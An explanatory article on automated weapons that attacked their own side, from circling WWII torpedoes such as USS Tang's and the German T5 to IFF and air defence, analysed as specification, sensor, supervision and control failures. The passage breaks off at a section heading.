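# Early automated weapons that attacked their own side, and what they show about specification error

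## How an automated weapon is told what to attack, and three ways it goes wrong

An automated weapon is one that, once launched or switched on, performs some part of finding, selecting or steering to a target without further human input. Examples include homing torpedoes, guided missiles and radar-directed guns that open fire by themselves. Armed forces have used homing weapons since the Second World War, and these weapons have occasionally hit submarines, ships, aircraft or troops on their own side. Militaries call harm to their own side fratricide. Self-targeting is the narrower case in which an automated weapon attacks its launcher, its own side's forces or their allies.

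An automated weapon can attack its own side for three different reasons. Its builders may have written a firing condition that friends also meet. Or the condition may be sound, but an instrument gives a false reading or a crew member who could stop the attack does not. The first is a specification error, which artificial intelligence researchers call a misspecified objective. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, observes that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do", which makes them reliable when the program suits the situation and maddening when it does not.

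"Automated weapon" is a broader term than the "autonomous weapon system" of current diplomacy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reserves "autonomous" for systems that both select and engage targets without human intervention, which excludes weapons that merely lock on to a target someone has already picked. A missile that a pilot fires at one particular aircraft is therefore not autonomous in the ICRC's sense, but it counts as automated because it steers by a signal and can end up on the wrong aircraft. Unguided shells and rockets do not count because they cannot change course in flight, and a soldier who mistakes a friend for an enemy and shoots does not count either. Both kinds of accident are useful only as a contrast.

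### From signal to attack

Richard Moyes's *Target profiles* (2019), written for the British non-profit Article 36, describes how these weapons work in three steps: sensor, analysis, and force. Errors are easier to trace if the process is divided into five steps: signal, measurement, criterion, steering or firing, and human check.

The seeker in a homing weapon detects a signal, which is some form of energy coming from an object. *Guest Editor's Introduction* (Palumbo, 2010), an overview of missile guidance from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes three arrangements. A passive seeker only receives what the object gives off, such as heat or stray radio waves. An active seeker carries its own transmitter and detects the echo. In a semi-active system, someone else, usually at the launch platform, points a beam at the object and the seeker follows the reflection, so whoever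 points the beam largely determines what the weapon attacks.

The seeker's readings are noisy. A passive seeker gives the direction of the source but not, readily, its distance. Software called a guidance filter turns the readings into a running estimate of where the object is and how it is moving. Here, "the measurement" means that estimate together with whatever else the weapon measures.

The target criterion, which comes next, is the measurable condition that makes the weapon treat something as a target. It may be as simple as "noise above a certain level" or may combine speed, height and heading.

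If an object meets the criterion, a gun fires at it or a missile steers toward it. Proportional navigation, one of the oldest steering rules, uses the line of sight, the imaginary line from missile to target. The missile turns at a rate proportional to how fast that line rotates. When the line stops rotating and the distance keeps shrinking, the missile and target are on a collision course. An autopilot converts each turn command into fin movements, the seeker measures the new geometry, and the loop repeats until impact. The rule doesn't take into account whose aircraft the target is, so it works equally well against a friendly one.

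A person can check the attack at several points along this chain. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) use the common labels: a human is "in the loop" if a person chooses the specific target, "on the loop" if the weapon chooses while a person watches and can halt it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapon systems in real time. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the supervisors of a fast defensive system may not have time to prevent a wrong attack, although they can prevent the next one. With a missile that finds its target only after launch, the check happens before launch. The pilot fires so that only the intended aircraft should be in the seeker's field of view when it switches on.

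### No sensor for "enemy"

An automated weapon cannot sense allegiance, so it relies on a stand-in for "enemy". A naval weapons textbook chapter, *Guidance and Control*, says that a homing device "reacts to some distinguishing feature of the target". A torpedo may follow propeller noise, and a missile may follow engine heat or the radar echo from a metal hull. An anti-radiation missile follows the emissions of a radar set. Other weapons use a place as the stand-in, flying to a coordinate and striking whatever is there.

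The pressure mine is the simplest example. A typical anti-personnel mine, as Article 36 describes it, explodes under a weight of more than about 10 kilograms. Its makers intend it for enemy soldiers, but the soldiers who laid it, a child or a goat can also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms has a narrower criterion, but either side's vehicles can set it off. Moyes concludes that the profile is "always only an approximation of intent".

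Builders can sometimes improve the approximation. A torpedo that responds only to the recorded sound of one enemy ship will rarely chase anything else, but it will also ignore a new enemy ship, and perhaps the same ship with a damaged propeller. Narrower criteria therefore spare more bystanders but miss more real targets. People settle this trade-off before launch. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports a widespread working assumption that such weapons match sensor data against a profile their operators fixed in advance, rather than defining their own target sets.

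### Identification friend or foe

Armed forces cannot detect whether a target is hostile, so they try to detect whether it is friendly. Identification friend or foe, or IFF, is a coded radio exchange between an interrogator, which sits with the weapon or its radar, and a transponder aboard the friendly aircraft or ship, which replies automatically. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter in a 1993 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory agency of the US Congress, explains the American Mark XII system. When the radar detects an object, an antenna pointing the same way sends a query at 1.03 gigahertz. A friendly transponder answers at 1.09 gigahertz in all directions, and the radar operator can tell which aircraft has replied because the reply lines up with the echo. In the encrypted military mode, the query carries up to 32 data pulses that prove it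 comes from a friend. Transponders ignore any other query, because otherwise an enemy could locate friendly aircraft by querying them.

The successor system, Mode 5, adds a last attempt to identify a friend. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a review by the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes a "lethal interrogation" that the shooter sends just before releasing a weapon. This signal can trigger a reply even from a transponder on standby.

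A valid reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much harder to interpret. It may come from an enemy, a neutral, or a friend whose transponder is broken or who never had one. An enemy may be jamming the exchange, or a friendly crew may have switched its transponder off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did this over hostile territory because they feared that queries would make the transponder give away their position. The fault can also be with the interrogator. DOT&E found that the Navy's Aegis air-defence system could not come online at the start of a 2013 joint exercise because the published instructions for setting up its interrogator were wrong.

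The strength of silence as evidence that an aircraft is hostile depends on the base rate, the share of friends and enemies among all aircraft in the sky. In an invented example, 2 of 100 aircraft are hostile, enemies never reply, and 5 per cent of friends fail to reply. The expected result is 2 silent enemies and 4.9 silent friends, so about seven in ten silent aircraft are friendly. If 50 of the 100 were hostile and the reply rates stayed the same, only about one in twenty silent aircraft would be friendly. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* makes the same point about wars in which one side dominates the air, where an unidentified aircraft picked at random probably belongs to that side.

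IFF cannot show whether an aircraft that doesn't reply is friendly or hostile, so people have to set a rule for how to treat it. *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), another chapter of the same report, contrasts two rules. Fighters protecting an aircraft carrier presume an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or harmless, because a single attacker that gets through can cripple the ship. Defenders of a wide area with several layers of defence presume the opposite, because the next layer can deal with an intruder they let pass. A friendly aircraft that doesn't reply is therefore shot down under the carrier's rule but let through under the other.

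### The criterion in symbols

Let $T$ be the set of intended targets, the things that the people using the weapon want it to hit. For any object $x$, let $m(x)$ be what the weapon measures of it, which may be one number or several. Let $C$ be the set of measurements that trigger an attack. The weapon attacks $x$ when $m(x) \in C$. Its users would like

$$m(x) \in C \iff x \in T$$

for every object the weapon is going to meet. If an enemy is in $T$ but its measurement falls outside $C$, the weapon misses a target. Self-targeting is the opposite failure: a friend $f$ is not in $T$, and yet $m(f) \in C$.

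Suppose a friend $f$ and an enemy $e$ produce the same measurement, $m(f) = m(e)$. Then no choice of $C$ can separate them, because any criterion that spares the friend also spares the enemy. The remaining options are to measure something else as well or to keep the friend away. IFF adds the reply to $m(x)$, and the criterion becomes "looks like a target and gives no valid reply". Air forces keep friends away by setting aside strips of airspace for missile batteries and barring their own aircraft from entering. The criterion "anything that flies" is hopeless in general, but it is adequate inside such a strip as long as everyone obeys the rule.

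### Specification error, sensor error, supervision lapse

To distinguish a bad criterion from a bad reading, let $m^*(x)$ be the value that a flawless sensor of the same kind would have measured.

A *specification error* occurs when the weapon measures a friend correctly and the measurement triggers an attack: $m(f) = m^*(f)$ and $m(f) \in C$. For example, an automatic gun that guards a harbour against low-flying missiles might fire at anything faster than 250 metres per second, lower than 100 metres and heading for the harbour. A friendly jet with a dead radio returns unannounced, flying towards the harbour at 260 metres per second and a height of 80 metres. The radar measures its speed, height and heading correctly, and the gun shoots it down because it meets all three criteria.

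A *sensor error* occurs when a reading is false or missing, and a true reading would have prevented the attack on the friend: $m(f) \in C$ but $m^*(f) \notin C$. Suppose a small friendly drone, which its owners have given up for lost, drifts back towards the same harbour at 40 metres per second. A radar fault makes the speed read as 260, and the gun fires. If the reading is false but the true value would also have triggered the gun, the error is in the criterion.

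A *supervision lapse* occurs when a person able to prevent or stop the attack lacks the information, time, training or inclination to do so. Suppose the harbour gun has a stop button, and the jet again comes home low and fast. This time the pilot has radioed ahead, but the officer who took the message went off shift without passing it on, so the new operator doesn't press the button.

A friend with a silent transponder falls partly into each of the first two classes. This is a sensor error because the identification equipment reported nothing when it should have reported "friend". But somebody also decided to treat silence as hostile, and that decision is part of the criterion.

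### The counterfactual test

Cases like this are the reason for judging each attack by counterfactuals instead of looking for a single cause. The three questions are whether the weapon would still have attacked the friend if its sensors and identification equipment had worked perfectly, if its criterion had been tighter, and if an informed and attentive operator had been in charge. Each "no" identifies a change that would have prevented the attack.

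The questions are trivial without limits. A sensor that detected allegiance would prevent every attack on the weapon's own side, so a "perfect" sensor here is one that accurately measures the quantities the weapon was built to measure. A criterion that nothing met would also prevent every such attack, so a tighter criterion must still let the weapon do its job. In the harbour, for example, a limit on the size of the radar echo would spare jets and still catch missiles. The imagined operator has only the information that others could have passed on in time and the controls that the weapon actually has.

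| Invented case | Still attacked with perfect sensors? | With a tighter criterion? | With an informed, attentive operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet with a dead radio | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drone with a false speed reading | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jet whose message went astray | Yes | No | No |
| Gun drive sticks, burst hits a friendly tug | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The jet whose message went astray gets two "no" answers, which is not a contradiction. *Avoiding Fratricide* treats an attack as a chain of detecting, classifying, deciding and carrying out, in which correct information at any one link could prevent the mistake. One group might claim that better knowledge of the battlefield would prevent 75 per cent of fratricide, another might claim the same for better IFF, and both could be right. The chapter cites a computer simulation of land combat in which either perfect tactical knowledge or perfect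 IFF alone eliminated fratricide entirely. This is less striking than it sounds because, as a footnote points out, anyone who knows where every friend is can identify them all by elimination. But it does show why the blame can't be divided in proportion to the number of "no" answers.

The stuck gun drive fits none of the three classes. The gun had fired at a real enemy missile, its reading was correct and its criterion sensible, and the burst was over before anyone could reach the button. This is a control fault, in which the weapon fails to carry out its steering or firing instruction. Palumbo's scheme places it at the end of the chain, between the autopilot's command and the movement of the fins. *Avoiding Fratricide* found that very few incidents of fratricide came from mechanical malfunction alone, but it reviewed human mistakes of every kind as well as automated weapons. Torpedoes with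 jammed steering were circling back towards their launchers before any weapon had a seeker.

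## Torpedoes that ran in a circle, 1879 to 1944

Before torpedoes could steer by sound, a torpedo crew worked out where the enemy ship would be, aimed at that spot and fired. A gyroscope then kept the torpedo on course without human help. These straight-running torpedoes only just count as automated weapons, because they held a direction rather than following a target. A few turned round and hit the ship that had fired them.

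The oldest case predates gyroscopic steering. In August 1879 the Peruvian ironclad *Huáscar* was raiding the Chilean coast during the War of the Pacific. Revista de Marina's *Combate de Antofagasta* (1979), an article in a Chilean naval journal, quotes an officer who sighted her smoke off the port of Antofagasta late in the morning of 28 August. The traditional Peruvian account is that around this time she launched a Lay torpedo at a Chilean warship there. An operator on the ship steered this type of torpedo by sending electrical signals down a cable that unreeled behind it. The torpedo swung round and headed for *Huáscar*, but Lieutenant Fermín Díez Canseco jumped into the sea and pushed it aside, and nobody died. It is uncertain whether a fouled cable, a jammed rudder or a wrong signal caused the turn. Because a person controlled it throughout, the Lay torpedo was remote-controlled rather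 than automated, so this kind of accident did not begin with automatic steering.

### How a gyroscope holds a course

The U.S. Navy training textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* (1957) explains how the Mark 15, a destroyer torpedo, steered. Other American torpedoes without seekers steered in much the same way.

The gyroscope is a heavy wheel spinning inside pivoted rings, and its axis keeps pointing in one direction however the torpedo turns. A pin locks the wheel in line with the torpedo until firing, when compressed air brings the wheel up to speed in just over half a second and the pin snaps out. The angle between the torpedo and the wheel's axis then shows how far the torpedo has turned off course. A linkage called the pallet mechanism checks this angle repeatedly. If the torpedo has swung to the left, the linkage moves a valve, and a piston driven by compressed air turns the rudders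 to the right.

The piston always moves all the way in one direction or the other, so the rudders constantly flick from side to side and the torpedo weaves very slightly along its course. This method steers well unless a part jams. A jammed valve, piston or rudder will probably leave the rudders hard over. A gyroscope that stays locked can have the same effect, because it turns with the torpedo. The pallet mechanism then detects no error to correct, and the rudders stay where they last were.

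Submarine tubes point along the hull, so a torpedo often has to turn onto its course after leaving the boat. Lone Sentry's *Torpedo Data Computer*, an extract from a 1944 US Navy manual, describes a short straight run followed by an arc of fixed radius. The gyroscope's setting determines the length of the arc. If the rudders stick during the turn, the torpedo keeps turning and runs in a circle.

At a steady speed $v$ and with the rudders fixed, the torpedo turns at a constant rate. Its path is a circle of some radius $R$, and it returns to the point where the turn began after a time

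$$t = \frac{2\pi R}{v}.$$

A torpedo running at 29 knots, or about 16.3 yards per second, in a circle with a radius of 100 yards travels 628 yards and returns to its starting point in about 39 seconds. In that time, a submarine 104 yards long moving straight ahead at 6 knots covers about 130 yards, so its stern has just passed the point where the torpedo left the bow. If the radius is less than about 80 yards, the submarine does not get clear unless it speeds up or turns.

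### USS *Tang*, October 1944

The speeds and the length in that example are those of the American submarine *Tang* and her last torpedo. The fullest account of her sinking is the Bureau of Ships' *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a chapter of a US Navy report on war damage. It draws on the survivors' statements and a narrative that her captain, Richard O'Kane, wrote from memory about a year later, after his release from a Japanese prison camp.

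On the night of 24 October 1944, *Tang* attacked a convoy in the Formosa Strait and left a transport crippled. She withdrew to about 10,000 yards from the escorts, and her crew spent an hour checking their last two torpedoes, both electric Mark 18s. They pulled each torpedo partly out of its tube, inspected the gyroscope and confirmed that the steering moved freely. *Tang* then crept back to within about 900 yards of the transport. O'Kane pointed the submarine at the aiming point so that neither torpedo would have to turn.

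The first torpedo ran true, but the second broke the surface and curved sharply left as soon as it was out of the tube. The men on the bridge could follow its glowing wake through half a circle. O'Kane called for emergency speed and tried to swing the stern clear, but this only moved the point of impact further aft. The torpedo hit the port side near the stern about 20 seconds after firing. The crew list in the Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)* has 87 names and marks nine survivors, so 78 men died. That account gives the date as 24 October, while *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, gives the 25th. The attack began in the evening and went on for hours, so the accounts may differ only on whether the sinking came before or after midnight.

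At 29 knots, the torpedo would have travelled about 326 yards in twenty seconds. If that was roughly one full circle, the radius was about 52 yards, half that in the worked example. At 6 knots, *Tang* would have moved only 68 yards, with about a third of the submarine's length still behind the launch point. A torpedo circling to the left would have approached from behind on the port side, where it struck. The real path was surely less regular than a circle, but the arithmetic fits the survivors' account well.

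O'Kane watched most of the circular run, so it is about as certain as such an event can be, but its mechanical cause is uncertain. The Bureau of Ships calls it a malfunction and does not name the part that failed. The explosion destroyed the torpedo, and the inspection an hour earlier had found nothing wrong.

### *Tullibee* and *Trinidad*

The evidence is much thinner for the submarine *Tullibee*, lost north of Palau on 26 March 1944. The Navy Department Library's *Tullibee (SS 284)* lists 80 men, one of whom survived. The survivor, gunner's mate Clifford Kuykendall, was on the bridge when *Tullibee* fired two torpedoes at a transport 3,000 yards away in squally weather. A minute or two later, a huge explosion threw him into the sea. He did not report seeing a torpedo turn, but he was sure by elimination that one had come back, because the crew knew the range and bearing of the enemy escorts.

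The Bureau of Ships' *Tabular Summary of U.S. Submarine Losses During World War II* is properly cautious about *Tullibee*, finding "no conclusive evidence" but considering a circular run "quite likely". Yet the same table gives her its top grade for accuracy, "certain", which is used for losses with a survivor's report. Cox lists her without qualification as sunk by a circular run, but notes that nobody knows which type of torpedo it was. Kuykendall's timing also differs from *Tang*'s. A minute at 29 knots would make a circle three times as wide, which could mean that the fault was different, that the torpedo was different, or that Kuykendall was dazed and guessing at the time.

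Other submarines may also have been sunk by their own torpedoes. *Tang* and *Tullibee* are recorded as probable or certain cases only because someone aboard each survived. *Growler* disappeared while attacking a convoy in November 1944, and the table gives both depth charges and her own torpedo as possible causes. It lists several more submarines as lost to unknown causes.

Many more people witnessed the British cruiser *Trinidad*'s accident, but accounts of it conflict. On 29 March 1942 she was protecting Convoy PQ 13, bound for northern Russia, when she met German destroyers. An official despatch in The Gazette, the British government's journal of record, describes brief fights in very low visibility and a torpedo hit on *Trinidad*. *Derek Law's Bibliography*, a guide to naval books, summarises a history by one of her crew, Frank Pearce, in which she fired the torpedo herself to finish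 off the destroyer *Z 26*. The explosion killed 32 men. *Trinidad* reached Russia and made temporary repairs, but German bombers crippled her on the way home and her escorts had to sink her, on 15 May according to *Eastern Front and Russian Convoys, June 1941-October 1942*.

In the best-known version, the cold upset the torpedo's gyroscope and it came round in a wide curve. Clash of Steel's *Convoys PQ13-QP9* blames the cold for trouble with both the gyroscope and the motor. Royal Marines History's *Loss of Trinidad by own Torpedo* does not mention a circle. In its account, the torpedo ran far below its expected 46 knots, and the cruiser zigzagged into its path. All three accounts are secondary, and it is hard to choose between them. Each describes a control fault, since the torpedo failed to hold either its course or its speed. The difference matters for prevention because a device that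 detects a reversed course does not protect against a torpedo that is only slow.

### The missing cut-out

A device to stop a circling torpedo is simple in principle. *MIL-G-19027D(OS)*, a US military specification for the gyroscope in the later Mark 37 torpedo, requires a set of "anticircular run" contacts. These close and shut the torpedo off if it turns 165 to 175 degrees away from its firing course in either direction.

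*Tang*'s torpedo almost certainly had no such device. The Bureau of Ships' *Submarine Report* (1949), published more than four years after she sank, states in a footnote to the chapter on her loss that the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was developing an anti-circular-run device to prevent a repetition. *Tullibee*'s torpedo, whatever its type, probably had none either. It isn't clear what *Trinidad*'s had.

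On the circle estimated above, *Tang*'s torpedo would have turned through 165 degrees in about nine seconds. The exploder in a Mark 18 took about 12 seconds to arm. A cut-out like the Mark 37's would therefore have stopped the motor before the exploder armed, with the torpedo roughly a hundred yards to port.

That assumes the gyroscope was working. The Mark 37's contacts measure the turn against the gyroscope's axis, so they detect a jammed rudder but can miss a gyroscope that is turning with the torpedo. Nobody knows which fault *Tang*'s torpedo had, so we can say only that a cut-out might have saved her.

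### Was the instruction wrong?

*Tang*'s last attack was close to a controlled experiment. Her crew fired two torpedoes of the same model at the same crippled ship, both set to run straight ahead. The first did, but the second circled back and sank the submarine. The difference must have been in the machinery or in some accident of the launch, so a better description of the target or a better choice of course would not have prevented the sinking.

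Better supervision would not have helped much either. O'Kane was watching and reacted almost at once, but he could not stop a torpedo after it left the tube. *Tang*'s loss therefore falls under a fourth cause, the control fault, along with the harbour gun's stuck drive. A locked gyroscope counts as a control fault, even though it is an instrument giving a false reading, because the reading concerns the torpedo's own heading and not what it is about to hit.

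A good reply is that the torpedo's requirements should have ruled out its coming back and blowing up its own submarine. On this view, the missing cut-out is itself a specification error.

*Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* lists the requirements for a practical torpedo, including an exploder that stays inoperable "while the torpedo is close to the firing ship". The list does not include a cut-out. The exploder cannot measure its distance from the firing ship, so it arms according to how far the torpedo has run. Water flowing past the torpedo turns a small impeller, and after enough turns the exploder is live and will go off against any solid object. In the Mark 18 this took about 200 yards of running. On a straight course, distance run is an excellent stand-in for distance from the submarine. But a torpedo running in a circle 104 yards across is never more than 104 yards from where it started,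 however far it travels. *Tang*'s exploder measured the distance run correctly and armed as designed, while the torpedo was still close enough to hit the submarine.

The arming condition was misspecified in that it included a situation the Navy did not want. That alone does not make the whole accident a specification error. Almost any breakdown can be redescribed as a missing requirement for some device that would have caught it, and by that reasoning a burst tyre is a flaw in the car's specification. *Tang*'s torpedo had a fine rule for where to go, but no rule for what to do after its steering failed. Either working steering or a working cut-out could have saved the submarine.

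How much blame the omission deserves depends on what the Navy knew. Cox describes a tendency to run in circles as the fourth major problem of the Mark 14, the standard American submarine torpedo, and writes that it was "never completely solved", although no American submarine is known to have been sunk by a circling Mark 14. The remedy was also fairly ordinary. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* reports that designers added anti-circular-run devices to some of the new torpedoes that steered by sound. It treats the danger to the launching vessel as a much smaller concern for conventional torpedoes, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of *Tang*. But the Navy could not have learned from *Tullibee* in time, because Kuykendall spent the rest of the war as a prisoner and came home only after *Tang* was lost. It seems fairest to call the missing cut-out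 a real weakness in the requirements by 1944, although the steering failure turned the torpedo round.

The cut-out also suits a straight-running torpedo particularly well, because such a torpedo never needs to turn back. The Mark 37, however, could chase a submarine by sound and had to manoeuvre freely to do so, so its specification calls for the anti-circular-run contacts to be withdrawn when the torpedo begins its attack.

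## Homing torpedoes and the submarines that fired them, 1943 to 1945

A torpedo that homes on sound must be free to turn in any direction, including back towards the submarine that fired it. Navies first had to deal with this problem in 1943. That May, Allied aircraft began dropping the American Mark 24, code-named Fido, on submerged German submarines. In September, U-boats began firing the T5, or Zaunkönig ("wren"), mainly at the escort ships that hunted them. The Mark 27, nicknamed Cutie, was a Mark 24 adapted for American submarines, which first fired it at Japanese escorts late in 1944.

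Frederick Milford's history for the Naval Submarine League identifies the "major new safety requirement" for homing torpedoes as not homing on the launching platform or any other friendly vessel. A homing torpedo can come back even when every part works, whereas a straight-running torpedo like *Tang*'s comes back only if its gyroscope or steering fails.

### Steering towards a noise

The T5, Mark 24 and Mark 27 all had passive seekers, which picked up sound through hydrophones, or underwater microphones. Most of the noise they steered by came from cavitation, which happens when a fast propeller forms small bubbles in the water that collapse noisily.

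The US Navy learned how the T5 worked by taking two of them from U-505, a U-boat it captured in June 1944. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American study, describes the mechanism. The torpedo had two hydrophones in its nose, one pointing 30 degrees left of straight ahead and the other 30 degrees right. A single amplifier switched between them 108 times a second. If both sides were equally loud, the output was steady. If one side was louder, the output pulsed at the switching rate, and the timing of the pulses showed which side it was.

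When the sound on one side was about 2 or 3 decibels louder than on the other, the rudder went hard over towards the louder side. The torpedo turned until the source had crossed its nose and the other side was louder, and then the rudder went hard over the other way. By repeating this, the torpedo weaved to the propeller.

The Mark 24 had four hydrophones around its middle, on the left, right, top and bottom. The torpedo's body partly blocked sound from the far side, so a source on the left registered more strongly on the left. A circuit subtracted one side's signal from the other's and turned the rudder in proportion to the difference. A similar circuit compared top and bottom, because a torpedo hunting submerged submarines also has to steer up and down. Until the sound was strong enough, the Mark 24 held a fixed depth. Because it repeatedly measured and corrected its course, the target-seeking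 torpedo later became a standard example in philosophical arguments about purpose.

Early electronics made the comparison difficult. Milford explains that engineers had trouble keeping separate left and right amplifiers in balance, so early American designs also switched one amplifier back and forth between the two sides. Badly matched amplifiers would have made one side seem louder than it was, and this sensor error would have steered the torpedo the wrong way. The single amplifier largely solved that problem, but a torpedo could still measure the sound correctly and home on the wrong ship.

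### A criterion of loudness

The T5's steering rule fits on one line. Let $L_\text{left}$ and $L_\text{right}$ be the sound levels on the two sides in decibels, and let $D$ be the difference needed to move the rudder. Then

$$\text{turn left if } L_\text{left} - L_\text{right} > D, \qquad \text{turn right if } L_\text{right} - L_\text{left} > D.$$

The rule does not account for whose propeller is making the noise. The two levels depend on how loud each source is, how far away it is and where it lies relative to the torpedo's nose. A friendly submarine can therefore affect the levels more than an enemy ship does because it is closer.

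Sound from a small source spreads out over an ever larger sphere, so its pressure falls in proportion to distance. If a source has a noise level $N$ at one metre, its level at $r$ metres is

$$L = N - 20\log_{10} r,$$

which means a loss of 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Suppose that a T5 has an escort 450 metres away on its right and a U-boat 150 metres away on its left, at equal angles from the nose. The U-boat is at one third of the escort's distance, so its sound loses less on the way, by

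$$20\log_{10} 3 \approx 9.5 \text{ decibels}.$$

If the U-boat's own noise is 9.5 decibels lower than the escort's, the two register as equally loud and the rudder gets no command.

If $D$ is 3 decibels and we ignore the little sound that each hydrophone picks up from the far side, the torpedo turns towards the U-boat when the U-boat is less than 6.5 decibels quieter than the escort. It turns towards the escort when the U-boat is more than 12.5 decibels quieter. Between those values, the difference between the hydrophones is too small to move the rudder, so the torpedo's course depends on which way it was already turning. A turn towards the U-boat tends to reinforce itself, because halving the distance to the U-boat adds 6 decibels on that side.

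*Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* reports that a ship is so much quieter at 7 knots than at 15 that the torpedo can home on it from only about one fifth of the distance. By the spreading formula, that is a drop in noise of about 14 decibels, more than enough to cancel the U-boat's advantage in the example. The figure is for surface ships, but submarines are also quieter at low speed, so a U-boat moving slowly on its electric motors was in much less danger from its own torpedo than one moving at high speed on the surface.

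The same rule sent torpedoes after things that were neither friend nor enemy. Tom Pelick, who worked on later American torpedoes, recounts a test of an early Mark 24 in another history for the Naval Submarine League. The torpedo immediately began homing towards a distant fishing boat, and the testers lost it. After the war a fisherman found it on the seabed, with the homing system still working after three years. Nobody was hurt, but this is a nearly pure example of specification error, because the hydrophones picked up the boat's noise and the torpedo steered towards it.

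The Allies also used the T5's homing rule against it. Its designers had intended it to steer toward the loudest sound in the water, and had assumed that sound would come from a ship. An escort could therefore tow a noisemaker as a decoy, usually a pair of steel bars that clattered together as water flowed between them. The *South-West Pacific Anti-Submarine Report* (Navy Office, Melbourne, 1943) describes a version towed 500 feet astern and "considerably louder than the noise of the ship". In October 1944 the US Navy ran its captured T5s against ships towing these devices. When the ship was making 15 knots or more, the torpedo could not overtake the noisemaker and weaved back and forth behind it. One torpedo did hit a ship, but only because the hull was in its path to the noisemaker.

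### What happened to U-972, U-377 and U-862

Nothing in the T5's steering rule prevented it from attacking a U-boat. It is much less certain whether a T5 ever sank the boat that fired it.

U-972 is the submarine usually named as one that may have been sunk by her own torpedo. She disappeared in the North Atlantic with her whole crew in the winter of 1943 to 1944, after a last signal in mid-December. The cause is conjecture, since nobody survived to describe the sinking and no other crew saw it. *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1944), the daily record of U-boat headquarters, still lists her as on operations on 16 January, about a month after that signal. Headquarters was evidently plotting where a silent boat ought to be, so the entry is not evidence that she was still afloat.

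A similar claim about U-377 was once more widely accepted but now looks weaker. On 15 January 1944 she reported attacking a group of warships with homing torpedoes, and nobody heard from her again. German stations picked up at least two garbled, unsigned distress messages around that time. After the war the Allies could not match her loss to any known attack, so a returning T5 seemed a reasonable explanation, and many writers accepted it for decades.

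Axel Niestlé, a historian of U-boat losses, has since attributed U-377's sinking to depth charges from the British warships *Wanderer* and *Glenarm* on 17 January. They attacked about 220 nautical miles from her last known position, two days after her report. She could have covered that distance at an average of only about 4.6 knots, and the attack took place roughly where she should have been on her way home. The uboat.net page on her captain, Gerhard Kluth, also gives 17 January as the date of her sinking. The match of time and place is circumstantial, but the only evidence for the torpedo theory is the garbled messages, which a boat under depth-charge attack could also have sent.

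U-862 is the case with potential witnesses, because she and her German crew survived the war. On her way to Penang in the summer of 1944, she fired a T5 at a tanker. According to the story, the torpedo circled back towards her, and she escaped by crash-diving and keeping silent. This is quite plausible but hard to interpret, because a crew can tell that a torpedo is coming back without knowing why. A jammed rudder, the same kind of control fault that sank *Tang*, would also have made the T5 run in a circle. The escape does not settle the cause, because the dive alone could have saved her whether or not the torpedo was following her noise.

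The lack of a confirmed sinking is weak evidence that none took place, because a U-boat lost with all hands left no one to report the cause, as the survivors of *Tang* and *Tullibee* did. On the Allied side, *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* counts 51 probable T5 hits on ships by the end of the war in Europe but warns that most of the torpedoes that missed left no trace. If the common figure of about 650 T5s fired in action is right, and U-972 and U-377 were both sunk by their own torpedoes, the rate would be about one self-sinking per 325 torpedoes fired, though the true rate could easily be zero.

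### The straight run

The T5's main built-in protection was an enabling run, in which it travelled straight under gyroscope control for about 400 metres before sound could move the rudder. At 24 knots, this took about 32 seconds. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* states that the run was meant to help prevent the torpedo from homing on the U-boat that fired it. The study gives the run as 500 metres and 30 seconds, but at the T5's measured speed of 24½ knots, the torpedo would cover only about 380 metres in 30 seconds, which supports the 400-metre figure.

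The torpedo's 400-metre straight run would not have put enough distance between it and the U-boat to protect a boat as noisy as the destroyer escort in the American trials, which was making 16 knots. One T5 steered directly for that ship when the torpedo's hydrophones took control 600 yards (about 550 metres) away, and another apparently turned towards it from 1,500 yards.

A U-boat's main protection from its own T5 was being behind it. The torpedo was 42 decibels less sensitive to sound from behind than to sound from its best direction. By the spreading formula, a source directly astern had to be about 126 times nearer than one in the best direction to register as strongly. As long as the torpedo kept moving away from the U-boat, it barely detected the boat.

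The protection disappeared if the torpedo turned round, which could happen in an ordinary attack. Escorts often charged straight at a U-boat. A T5 that missed such a ship and turned to follow its propellers would be heading towards the boat that had fired it.

The T5 also had a switch that set what it did when it lost the sound. On the NS setting, it returned to its original gyroscope course after a few seconds. On WS, which crews used when firing from ahead of the target, it kept turning in its tightest circle until it picked up a sound again. The designers needed WS because many torpedoes fired from ahead could not turn sharply enough to hit on the first pass. But the torpedo completed this circle, which had a radius of about 80 yards, about every 40 seconds, and each time its hydrophones pointed in every direction, including towards the U-boat.

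*Current Order No. 63 of November 43* (1943), a German order on how to use the T5, told U-boats to keep one bow and one stern torpedo ready at night in case they met an enemy unexpectedly. It specified "steering West-South" for these torpedoes, which almost certainly means WS. If so, a crew firing in a hurry, probably from the surface, would have used the setting more likely to make the torpedo turn back toward the U-boat.

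A longer straight run would have made the U-boat safer but the torpedo less useful against close escorts, the targets U-boat captains most wanted to hit. German firing tables required the target's propellers to be at least 200 metres ahead of the torpedo when the hydrophones took over. An escort closer than that was too near for a reliable homing shot.

American designers dealt with the same problem later. Milford writes that an improved Mark 27 had a gyroscope to keep it running straight before it began searching, but that manufacturers had completed only six when the war ended. The version that submarines used in combat seems to have had no such straight run. It was a lightly modified Mark 24, whose four hydrophones covered nearly every direction. Unlike the T5, it was probably sensitive to sound from astern, so the crews that fired it needed some other protection.

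### Ceilings and floors

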